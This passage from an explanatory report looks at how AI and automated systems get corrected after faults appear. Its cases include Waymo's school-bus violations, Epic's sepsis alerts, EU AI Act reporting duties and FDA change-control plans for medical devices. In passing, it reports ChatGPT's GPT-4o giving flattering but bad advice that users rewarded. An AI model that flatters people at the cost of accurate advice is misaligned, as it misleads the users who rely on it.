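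Later violations are better evidence. Waymo received another citation on 1 December, and by the middle of January the district had counted 24 violations, five more in a little over eight weeks, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. If schools were open for about six of those weeks, the rate fell from 1.5 a week to about 0.8. This is consistent with Waymo's claim of a "material improvement", but the numbers are small enough that there would be about a 12% chance of five or fewer violations in six weeks even if the rate had not changed.

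Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. In US vehicle law, a recall is a formal process for correcting a safety defect, and it does not have to take any car off the road. Waymo had already updated all 3,067 affected cars, so the recall mostly put on record a repair that it had finished 23 days earlier. (A medical-device company may need a regulator's approval before it makes such a change.)

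In the recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. That list leaves out at least seven of the 19 violations in Austin, as well as the citation of 1 December. Some of these cars may have passed buses for other reasons, which this repair might not have addressed.

At least one later incident had a different immediate cause, an error by the human overseeing the car. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus too. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety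 Board, which investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements.

Whether a fix removed one cause and whether it stopped the behaviour are therefore separate questions. The repair may well have stopped Waymo's cars from driving on because they calculated that they were blocking the bus, but it did not stop them from passing school buses. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that another car did so on 25 March, while children were boarding. Parents and schools care whether the behaviour has stopped, so a company should keep measuring what people complained about even after it has repaired one cause.

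On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to investigate whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had found came after Waymo said the repair was complete. The problem therefore continued, but it did not necessarily get worse, because the period after the repair was much longer. If a fleet had 10 incidents in the two months before a repair and 12 in the ten months after it, most would have come after the repair, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 5 to 1.2.

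Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but the period includes a summer, when few school buses were running, and police can cite only violations that someone sees or records. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the repair was adequate.

To judge a repair, an investigator needs to know how often the system had an opportunity to fail. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which software each car was running at the time of an incident, and whether a remote worker was involved. Investigators can use the software version to tell whether a car was still waiting for the repair or the repair had failed, and knowing the worker's role helps them distinguish software errors from human ones.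 If repaired cars encountered 3,000 stopped buses without a violation, the shortcut from the previous section (3 divided by the number of tests) would put the true violation rate at no more than about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

### People who never complain

NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025 because of one media report about a car in Atlanta. It had no complaints on file, but it judged that earlier incidents were very likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

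The Austin school district's bus drivers had not reported any problems with Waymo, but the news from Atlanta led the district to review footage from its bus cameras. The footage showed Waymo cars illegally passing the buses, as FOX 7 Austin reported in *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A district without cameras could have had just as many violations and counted none. A company that compares cities by complaints might then conclude that its cars drive worst in the city that checks most carefully.

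Correction also takes longer when few of the people harmed report the fault. Suppose a fault harms 20 people a day, and the company investigates after five complaints. If one in ten of those people complains, the investigation will start after two or three days. If one in a hundred complains, it will start after about 25 days, by which time the fault will have harmed around 500 people. The company could investigate after fewer complaints, but it would then investigate more false alarms. It could also look for faults without waiting for complaints, by checking a random sample of outputs.

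Some people do not complain because they do not know anything went wrong. A ChatGPT user who received flattering but bad advice may have given it a thumbs-up. A child on a school bus may not notice a car passing the bus illegally. Someone who does not use X may never see the image a stranger made of them with Grok, even though they have the strongest reason to complain about it.

People harmed before a company corrects its system are hard to help afterwards. OpenAI's two statements about GPT-4o described how it would improve later releases, but offered nothing to people who had already acted on bad advice. Contacting them would have been hard because OpenAI would have had to search private conversations and judge which advice was harmful. X promised to remove images of child sexual abuse and non-consensual nudity, which partly helps the people shown in them. But X cannot delete copies that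 users have saved or posted elsewhere, and people who do not know that an image of them exists will not know to look for copies.

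## What can a deployer do when only the provider can change the system?

OpenAI, xAI and Waymo could repair their own systems, but a deployer that buys a system from another company usually can't. A benefits agency that finds a fault can change how its staff use the system, or stop using it, while it waits for the provider to change the software. The table shows what the provider and the deployer each usually control.

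| | The agency (deployer) | The software company (provider) |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Whether to use the system, and for which cases | Whether to keep offering it |
| Thresholds | Which scores lead to a check | How the model calculates the scores |
| Instructions | Rules for staff and, in some products, extra instructions to the model | Built-in instructions and filters |
| Review | Who reviews outputs, and how long they have | What the reviewer's screen can show |
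| Data | The records that staff enter | The data that trained the model |
| Updates | Sometimes, when to install them | What they change, and when they come out |

If the provider built its system on another firm's model, it may also have to wait for that firm to act. The agency's report and the repair then both pass through two companies.

The agency can still protect people in the meantime. In an earlier example, a system made 2,000 decisions a day and got 40 wrong, 22 of them among the 200 that concerned recent immigrants. The agency could assign those 200 cases to staff, who would decide them without the system. If the staff made no mistakes, this would immediately remove 55% of the errors. At 12 minutes a case, it would take 40 hours of work a day, or five full-time officials, so an agency that is short of staff may be tempted to wait for the provider to change the system.

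### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and doctors try to treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. A hospital could choose the score at which staff received an alert, but Epic decided how the model calculated the score.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021 that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients and caused spurious alerts. Andrew Wong and colleagues found a similar surge at 24 US hospitals when they compared the three weeks before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Some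 of the extra alerts may have been justified, since COVID-19 can make people gravely ill, but staff still had many more to check.

The model had performed poorly even before the pandemic. In June 2021, Wong and other colleagues published an external validation in JAMA Internal Medicine, based on 38,455 stays at the Michigan hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them involved sepsis, so it missed 67% of the cases and 88% of the stays it flagged were false alarms. Given one random patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the patient with sepsis higher about 63% of the time, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

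The hospital couldn't solve this by moving the threshold. A lower one would have caught more cases but produced more false alarms, and a higher one would have done the reverse. Switching the alerts off meant losing the correct ones too, but most of those probably made little difference to patients. Doctors had already given antibiotics promptly in all but 183 of the 843 stays with correct alerts.

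Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In October 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins and now recommended training the model on each hospital's own patients before use. The report came 30 months after Michigan switched off its alerts and about 15 months after the validation. Epic may have begun the work earlier or for other reasons, so these intervals do not show how long the repair took. Michigan's decision spared its own staff the alerts but did little for other hospitals with the model, which had to discover the problem themselves or wait for the published results.

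The 2021 figures describe the original model, so they don't show how well the revised one works. Local training shifts some control to the hospital, which now has to supply good data and test the result. From January 2025, a US federal rule required companies that sell certified patient-record software to tell hospitals how they had developed and tested the predictive models they supply. In December 2025, the government proposed dropping this requirement.

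### Contracts, fixed versions and downloaded weights

A deployer has the most influence over its provider before it signs the contract. It can ask for a named person who receives fault reports, a deadline for a first answer, notice before each update and access to the logs. A provider can more easily promise to disable a faulty feature within a day and repair it later than to repair any fault within, say, ten days, because nobody knows the cause in advance. But a small agency may have to accept the provider's standard terms.

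EU law helps providers more than deployers here. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the firm that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the July 2026 amendments, a company can now be fined for breaching this rule. The rule does not cover the contract between the provider and a deployer such as a benefits agency.

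Canada does impose contract terms on suppliers to its own departments. The 2023 text of its directive on automated decisions, which the government published alongside proposed amendments, required suppliers of proprietary software to give the department every released version. It also reserved the government's right to test the system for an audit, investigation or court case. A department can use the old versions to find out whether a fault came with the latest update or was already there.

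Many companies that sell access to AI models let customers stay on a fixed version until the provider retires it. A firm on a fixed version would not receive a new fault like ChatGPT's flattery until it updated, and its tests of how well reviewers catch errors would stay relevant for longer.

But a fixed version also delays repairs. Suppose the agency's staff miss 20 errors a day and the provider releases a repair after 10 days. If the agency gets updates automatically, 200 errors go uncaught. If it uses a fixed version and tests the repair for 5 days first, 300 do. The contract could let the agency postpone ordinary updates but have the provider offer urgent repairs separately, each small enough to test in a day.

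A deployer has the most freedom when it downloads a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's output. The deployer can then run the model on its own computers, keep any version for as long as it likes and retrain it without asking anyone. An agency with good engineers could correct a fault without waiting for the model's developer to respond.

Once others hold a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them and may not even know who has them. It can publish a corrected version and a warning, but each holder has to see the warning and decide to switch. The developer can restrict access, change the built-in instructions or roll back to an earlier version only on copies it still runs.

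EU legislators have recognised this limit in one area. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. According to its introduction, when users get around a provider's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the particular system, including how it was released, for example as open source. This is realistic, but it means that the people in the images have less protection when anyone can download the system.

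### What the EU requires after a fault

Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using it as instructed may create an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

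The agency can suspend the system without the provider's help, and doing so can stop the harm at once. But the agency still has 2,000 decisions to make each day. If it has no plan for working without the system, its managers will be reluctant to conclude that the risk is unacceptable.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and inform deployers. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers systems that deployers already have. However, a system can make mistakes without breaching the Act. If the instructions state an error rate of 2% and the agency finds the same rate, Article 20 may not entitle the agency to a better model, in which case it would have to rely on its contract.

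Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the authority. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidance, lists the outcomes that count:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

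Under the draft, a breach of fundamental rights counts only if it is serious and affects many people. A hiring system that excludes applicants by ethnicity would count, but a system that wrongly refuses one family a benefit probably would not.

An incident still counts when the harm is indirect, for example when a doctor relies on a wrong analysis of a scan and gives the wrong treatment. A provider therefore can't avoid reporting it by pointing out that a human made the final decision.

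The table combines the time limits in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of *Article 73* with those in Article 20 and the draft guidance.

| Who acts | What they must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Tell the provider about a serious incident | Immediately, which the draft guidance takes to mean within 24 hours |
| Provider | Report a serious incident | 15 days |
| Provider | Report a death | 10 days |
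| Provider | Report a widespread infringement, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Authority | Take appropriate measures | 7 days after receiving the report |
| Provider | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaches the Act | Immediately, with no number of days |

The provider's deadlines for reporting an incident run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of it. The provider must report sooner if it establishes before the deadline that the system probably caused the harm. It may send an incomplete report first.

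None of the fixed deadlines applies to repair. Suppose a credit-scoring system starts to reject people from certain neighbourhoods on 1 March. A bank notices on 1 June and tells the provider the next day, the provider reports it on 16 June, and a corrected model arrives in September. Everyone has met the fixed deadlines, but the fault has lasted six months. Whether it affected people for three months or six depends mainly on whether the bank suspended the system in June.

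The authority can speed up the response. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) notes that the authority's measures may include a recall or a ban on further sales. The authority can order a system off the market much faster than anyone can retrain a model, so these powers are better for stopping harm than for restoring a working service.

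Reporting can also complicate a repair. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But during the investigation, it must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. According to Freshfields, the draft's examples of such changes include updating a component that was directly involved, overwriting data and changing logs. The provider does not need to wait for the authorities' permission, so it can send a short first report, save a copy of the faulty version and its logs, and install the repair on the same day.

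### When the provider does not answer

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that cannot reach the provider about a serious incident takes over the duties in Article 73, as far as they can apply to a deployer. The draft guidance counts a provider as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours. If an employer discovers on Friday evening that its recruitment system has been rejecting women, and the provider's office is closed until Monday, the duty to report would pass to the employer by Saturday evening.

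This prevents an unresponsive provider from keeping an incident from the authorities, but it doesn't give the employer the means to carry out all of its new duties. The employer can report the incident, preserve its records, assess the harm and stop using the system, but it can't examine the training data or correct the model. Before buying the system, it should therefore check whether the provider responds at weekends.

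The 24-hour limits are not settled law. The European Commission consulted on the draft guidance from 26 September to 7 November 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It planned to develop the guidance further in 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. After the July 2026 amendments, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still described the guidance as a draft in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. Even a final version would only be the Commission's interpretation of the Act.

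Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus left the Act's general application date unchanged, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) adds that the Omnibus's postponement is limited to Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. But Chapter III contains Article 6, which defines high-risk systems. The Commission's slides on its original proposal, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), explain that until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk, so duties elsewhere in the Act that concern high-risk systems have no practical effect.

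Latvijas Banka confirms that in practice the reporting duty starts on the same postponed dates as Article 14, which are December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and August 2028 for those in regulated products. The duties in Articles 20, 25 and 26 also start on these dates.

Even then, some incidents will be reported under other rules or to another authority. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, so a death caused by an insulin pump would be reported under the device rules. Under the Omnibus, some reports go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead of a national authority. This applies to most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. A deployer may therefore need to find out who developed the model to know which authority is responsible.

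### How a local repair can make the deployer a provider

A deployer able to repair a system may have a legal reason not to. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) points out that, under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. Broadly, a modification is substantial if it was not planned for in the original assessment and either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

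Suppose the agency runs a downloaded model that misreads foreign payslips. It could retrain the model on a few thousand local examples and perhaps halve the 22 daily errors among recent immigrants. If this counted as a substantial modification, the agency would have to assess the system's conformity, write the technical documentation, run a quality management system and report serious incidents. Meeting these requirements might take months, even if the retraining took a week. The agency's lawyers might well advise against retraining the model.

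The agency would also lose some of its protection. Under the amended Article 25(2), the original company is no longer the provider of the modified system, so it would no longer have a duty under Article 20 to correct that system, and the agency would have to deal with the next fault itself.

The Omnibus softens this by specifying how the original provider must help. The provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. It does not have to do any of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. As worded, this exception covers a general tool that a deployer adapts for a high-risk use, not a system that was high-risk from the start.

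The rule has a sound purpose. Retraining a model on immigrants' payslips could make it worse for self-employed people, and someone has to test for that and take responsibility for the result. The original provider can't reasonably do that for a change it never saw. But a deployer that isn't sure whether a change is substantial may avoid even small, safe repairs. A provider can reduce this problem by stating in advance which adjustments deployers may make and testing the system across that range. An agency can also leave the model unchanged and give the affected cases to staff, which is less efficient but protects the same people.

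### Records that lead to a repair

A deployer that can't repair the system needs to persuade the provider to repair it, and good records help. In November 2024, the Government of Canada drafted amendments to its directive that would require departments to document complaints from clients, unexpected impacts, and cases where staff overrode the system. Departments would have to use these records and their regular monitoring of outcomes to identify problems and take corrective action. The 2023 text required monitoring but not these records.

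The government may not have adopted this requirement in the same words in June 2025, so a department should check the current directive before relying on the draft's wording.

Each of the three records can reveal faults that the others miss. Overrides show errors that staff noticed, and complaints show errors that they let through. Unexpected impacts can include harm from outputs that were technically correct, such as a letter so confusing that people stop claiming. An agency that keeps all three can also combine weak evidence. Two complaints about foreign payslips point to a fault if staff also recorded 45 overrides for the same reason, though on their own they might look like bad luck.

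To help the provider reproduce the fault, each record should contain the system's version, the information it received, what it proposed and what the right answer was. The agency will usually have to remove names and other personal data before sharing the records, which is much easier with 47 well-kept records than with a year of emails.

The draft sets no deadline for corrective action, and a duty on a department cannot force a supplier to release a fix. The department can still suspend the system for the affected cases, tell reviewers what to look for and reopen old decisions. It can also use the records to identify which decisions to reopen, because they show which kinds of case went wrong and since when.

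The draft would also require a department to make sure people have timely, effective and easy-to-use ways to challenge a decision. This should bring in more of the complaints that the department needs to show the provider.

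## When does a correction need a regulator's approval?

A provider may need a regulator's approval before it can release a repair. Waymo repaired its cars before it filed a recall, but the maker of a medical device in the United States often needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change its software. This rule protects patients from badly tested changes. For example, a retrained model that raises fewer false alarms might also miss more emergencies. But while the FDA examines a repair, patients remain exposed to the old fault unless hospitals stop using the device.

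### Which changes need a new submission?

Nearly all AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer needs a new clearance for any later change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) applies this test to software.

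| What the software change does | Is a new clearance likely to be necessary? |
|---|---|
| Strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect | No |
| Only restores the specifications that the FDA last cleared | No |
| Creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control | Yes |
| Adds or changes a safeguard that is necessary to prevent serious harm | Yes |
| Could significantly affect clinical performance | Yes |

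A change can need a new clearance whether its effect is good or bad. A company that changes its software to reduce a known risk, or because the device has hurt patients, will probably need one. The repairs that matter most for safety are therefore among the most likely to wait for clearance. The requirement covers these repairs because a change meant to make a device safer can have other consequences. The FDA gives the example of an operating-system upgrade that unexpectedly affects other software in the device.

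Manufacturers must compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, not with the previous version. If a manufacturer raises an alarm threshold slightly every month, the total change may eventually need clearance even though no single step did. When a manufacturer makes several changes at once and only one needs clearance, it can release the others immediately, as long as they work independently of that one.

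The riskiest devices need premarket approval instead of 510(k) clearance, and the rule for changing them is broader. According to the FDA, any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a new application, even if the effect is not significant.

### Getting permission in advance

A manufacturer can get permission for a change before making it by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without another submission. The changed device must remain safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Congress provided for these optional plans in December 2022.

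FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The final version of December 2024, which is the source of the details and examples here, recommends the same three. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August version also has a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

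In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan might cover retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving results for a group of patients the device already serves. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether they will apply everywhere or only at particular hospitals.

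The modification protocol explains how, for each change, the manufacturer will manage the data, retrain the model, evaluate the new version and release the update. Before seeing any results, the manufacturer sets the performance that a new version must achieve. It should also keep the test data away from the people developing the model, since a model adjusted to suit the test would look better than it is. The FDA's questions about the update include how users will learn of it, whether they can decline it, how the manufacturer will notice worse results in one group of patients, and whether there is a plan for rollback.

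The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, officials explained that for each change, a manufacturer should compare the original device with a version that has only that change. It should then consider how the changes affect one another and what they do together. The combined effect matters because changes can each look beneficial by themselves, as the parts of OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o did.

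A manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may be selling the device illegally, and the FDA can seize the device or go to court.

### One change inside the plan and one outside

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the model's sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) stays within a fixed margin of the original.

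The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 percentage points, which makes the limit 87%. The manufacturer tests the retrained model on 2,000 unstable patients, and the model detects 1,780, or 89%. Allowing for chance, the true sensitivity is probably at least 87.5%, which is above the limit. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the new version without a new submission. It must still record the change, and it should update the labelling and tell users. If the manufacturer had tested only 200 patients and the model had detected 178, the result would also be 89%, but the true figure could be as low as about 84%, so the new version would fail the plan's test.

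In the FDA's other scenario for this software, the manufacturer finds that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to add this to the device's indications for use. Earlier warnings might save lives, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission.

Even a change listed in the plan can require a new submission. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for a particular group of patients, as its plan allows. It still needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

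### When nobody expected the fault

A plan lists changes rather than faults, so it can help with an unexpected fault if the right repair is on the list. Suppose the intensive-care software starts to miss unstable patients because a hospital is treating more elderly people than before. If the plan allows retraining to improve detection, the manufacturer can retrain the software even though nobody foresaw the cause. If the software instead misreads a new kind of sensor and needs a safeguard that isn't in the plan, the manufacturer can't simply add it to the plan, because changing a plan generally needs a new submission too.

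Manufacturers could try to cover more unexpected problems by writing broader plans, but the FDA would find it hard to judge in advance whether a vaguely described repair was safe. It therefore asks for plans that list specific changes and specific tests for them.

The rules leave some room for urgent repairs. If the manufacturer only restores the cleared specifications, it probably needs no new clearance. If the repair alters the device, the FDA can sometimes review it as part of the recall, according to *510(k) Requirements During Firm-Initiated Recalls*, an older FDA memorandum that the 2017 guidance still recommends. But if the manufacturer can't provide enough information for that review, for instance because the repair needs extensive testing, it must go through the 510(k) process and may not market the altered device until the FDA clears it.

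The FDA will speed up that review only if it agrees that there is an urgent need for the device. The decision depends on that need rather than on how dangerous the fault is. This makes sense if hospitals can do without the device and switch it off, but it is less reassuring if they keep using the faulty version during the review.

The manufacturer must also report to the FDA any repair it makes to reduce a risk to health. This duty is separate from the need for clearance, so a company that has reported a repair may still need clearance for it.

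### The EU's test for a changed system

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only its current deployer will keep using it. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

For most stand-alone systems, a correction doesn't need a regulator's approval. The provider of a system for recruitment, credit scoring or public benefits carries out the assessment itself, so the delay depends on how quickly it can repeat its tests and update its documents. Some biometric systems, and many medical devices under the EU's separate device rules, need an assessment by an outside body, so their providers may also have to wait for that body.

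Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined the changes to the system and its performance at the original assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The provider of a system that doesn't learn in use could make a similar argument from Article 3(23), because that article's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes planned in the original assessment.

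This resembles the American plan, but with a weaker check. The FDA examines a manufacturer's plan before authorising it, whereas the provider of a benefits system would usually assess its own. The provider could therefore act sooner, but a plan that allowed too much might go unnoticed until something went wrong.

The Act does not specify how large a change in performance must be to affect compliance. Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). Providers have some time before Article 43 applies, since it is among the postponed provisions.

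Article 20 requires a provider to correct a non-compliant system immediately, but Article 43(4) may require a new assessment of the corrected version. The provider can comply with both by disabling the system first and releasing the repair after the assessment. If people can't do without the system, Article 46 lets an authority permit its temporary use before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. A faulty benefits system would probably not qualify, and for medical devices only the exceptions in device law apply.

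### A threshold, a retrained model and a rollback

The table applies the two sets of rules to three common corrections. The US column is about devices with 510(k) clearance.

| Correction | US medical device | High-risk system in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Changed threshold | New clearance likely if clinical performance could change significantly and no plan covers it | New assessment if the provider did not plan it and it affects compliance |
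| Retrained model | No new submission if a plan covers it and the model passes the plan's tests; otherwise a new one is likely | No new assessment if the provider fixed the change in advance; otherwise it depends on the effect on compliance |
| Rollback | Probably no new clearance if it restores the specifications the FDA last cleared | Probably no new assessment if the earlier version passed one and still complies |

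Changing a threshold can affect patients as much as a new model, even if it only means editing one number. Suppose a device scores scans from 0 to 100 and alerts a doctor at 70. Lowering the threshold to 60 might help it find 95 in 100 tumours instead of 90, but double the false alarms. The manufacturer can avoid a new submission by testing every threshold from 55 to 75 before it first applies for clearance, and letting hospitals choose within that range. A hospital that moves from 70 to 60 is then using the device as the FDA cleared it. An EU provider could include a similar range in its original assessment.

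Retraining is harder to classify in the EU. Suppose that retraining a benefits system to read foreign payslips reduces errors among immigrants but adds a few among self-employed people, while overall accuracy stays above the documented level. The provider could argue that the system still complies. A regulator could reply that new training data must be checked for bias, and that the Act's requirements cover more than average accuracy. A provider that expects to retrain its system should therefore describe the retraining and its limits in the original assessment.

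Rolling back to the previous version doesn't always restore the version the FDA last cleared. Suppose the FDA cleared version 1 of a device and the manufacturer released versions 2 and 3 under its plan. If version 3 is faulty, going back to version 1 restores the cleared specifications. Version 2 may be better, and the manufacturer can return to it easily if the plan allows for rollback. But if the FDA had cleared version 3 through a new submission, version 1 would no longer be the last cleared version, and the manufacturer would have to evaluate a return to it like any other change.

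### Recalls of AI medical devices

The best-known evidence on how often AI medical devices need correcting is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025). In November 2024, the researchers looked up 950 AI devices in the FDA's recall database and found that 60 of them (6.3%) had been recalled. These 60 devices accounted for 182 recalls, because the researchers counted each pairing of a device with an FDA recall number as a separate recall.

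| Cause, according to the manufacturer | Recalls |
|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis or measurement | 109 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 |
| Physical hazard | 14 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 |

The other two recalls presumably belong to the study's fifth category, changes after release. This doesn't show that updates rarely cause recalls, since a faulty update could also lead to a wrong measurement.

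Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) began within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. But recalls were concentrated in few devices. About 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year, and about 92% had none in their first five years.

When the study ended, 108 recalls were still open, and 20 of them had been open for more than three years. Some of these faults may have been repaired, because a recall can stay open after the company has finished the work. The figures therefore don't show how long corrections took or how much of any delay came from waiting for the FDA.

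The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. But Lee and colleagues used public FDA records, so other researchers can check the numbers.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, a newer study of 903 AI devices, found that devices with missing information about supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Recalls may also be more common where incorrect use had been a problem. The estimated rate was 3.3 times as high, but the range of uncertainty, 0.97 to 10.71 times, just includes no difference. If people misread a device's output, retraining the model may not help, and the manufacturer may need to change the screen or the instructions instead.

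Like complaints, recalls are an imperfect measure of faults, since companies that look harder may find more. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so they did not count faults that companies fixed in routine updates.

It would help to know whether devices with a change plan get repaired sooner, but the FDA does not appear to publish even a count of authorised devices that have one. Researchers could count them, because the FDA names the plan in its letter authorising the device and recommends describing it in the public summary. They would then need to find out how often manufacturers use their plans, since a manufacturer may never make the changes in its plan.

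### Review first, or release and check?

The best evidence for prior review is the link between missing clinical tests and recalls. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. Recalls of these devices also covered more units on average (12,193 compared with 6,523). Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, wants companies to conduct human studies before clearance or receive "approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work" (Optometry Times, 2025).

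The link doesn't prove that testing prevents recalls, because companies that test more may also build better devices. The study also covered new devices, not updates to existing ones. The FDA had reviewed and cleared all 950 devices, including those without clinical validation, so the study is better evidence for asking companies for clinical tests than for having the FDA review more updates in the same way.

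Supporters of faster updates can point out that review before release misses problems that appear only in use. Healthcare Brew cites a March 2025 research review which found that even AI programs with strong clinical data before release often perform worse in varied real-world settings. Epic's sepsis alerts also surged at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and nobody could have tested the model on those patients beforehand. When conditions change after release, a long wait for approval to update a system can leave patients with one that no longer suits them.

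A review justifies the wait only if it prevents at least as much harm as the delay allows. As a rough example, suppose a fault harms 2 patients a day and the review of its repair takes 90 days, during which the fault harms 180 people. If one repair in ten contains a serious new fault and reviewers would find half of these, one review in twenty stops a bad repair. The review then makes up for the delay only if a bad repair released without it would harm at least 3,600 patients (20 × 180) before anyone stopped it. A company that monitors its device closely should notice long before then, but a fault that makes a device miss a disease can go unreported for a long time.

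Prior review is easier to justify if hospitals can stop using the device while they wait. The fault then harms nobody, though patients lose whatever good the device would have done. Prior review is also easier to justify for a new feature, because no existing fault is harming patients during the review.

Letting a company release a repair before it has been fully checked works only if someone checks it afterwards. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data, and a regulator could adapt this to urgent repairs. A company that had tested a repair itself could release it at once, on condition that it sent the regulator results from real use within, say, 30 days. If the results were missing or poor, the permission would end and the company would have to roll back the repair or withdraw the device. The regulator would need to set the required results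 in advance, as it does in a change control plan, so that the company couldn't choose a flattering measure afterwards.
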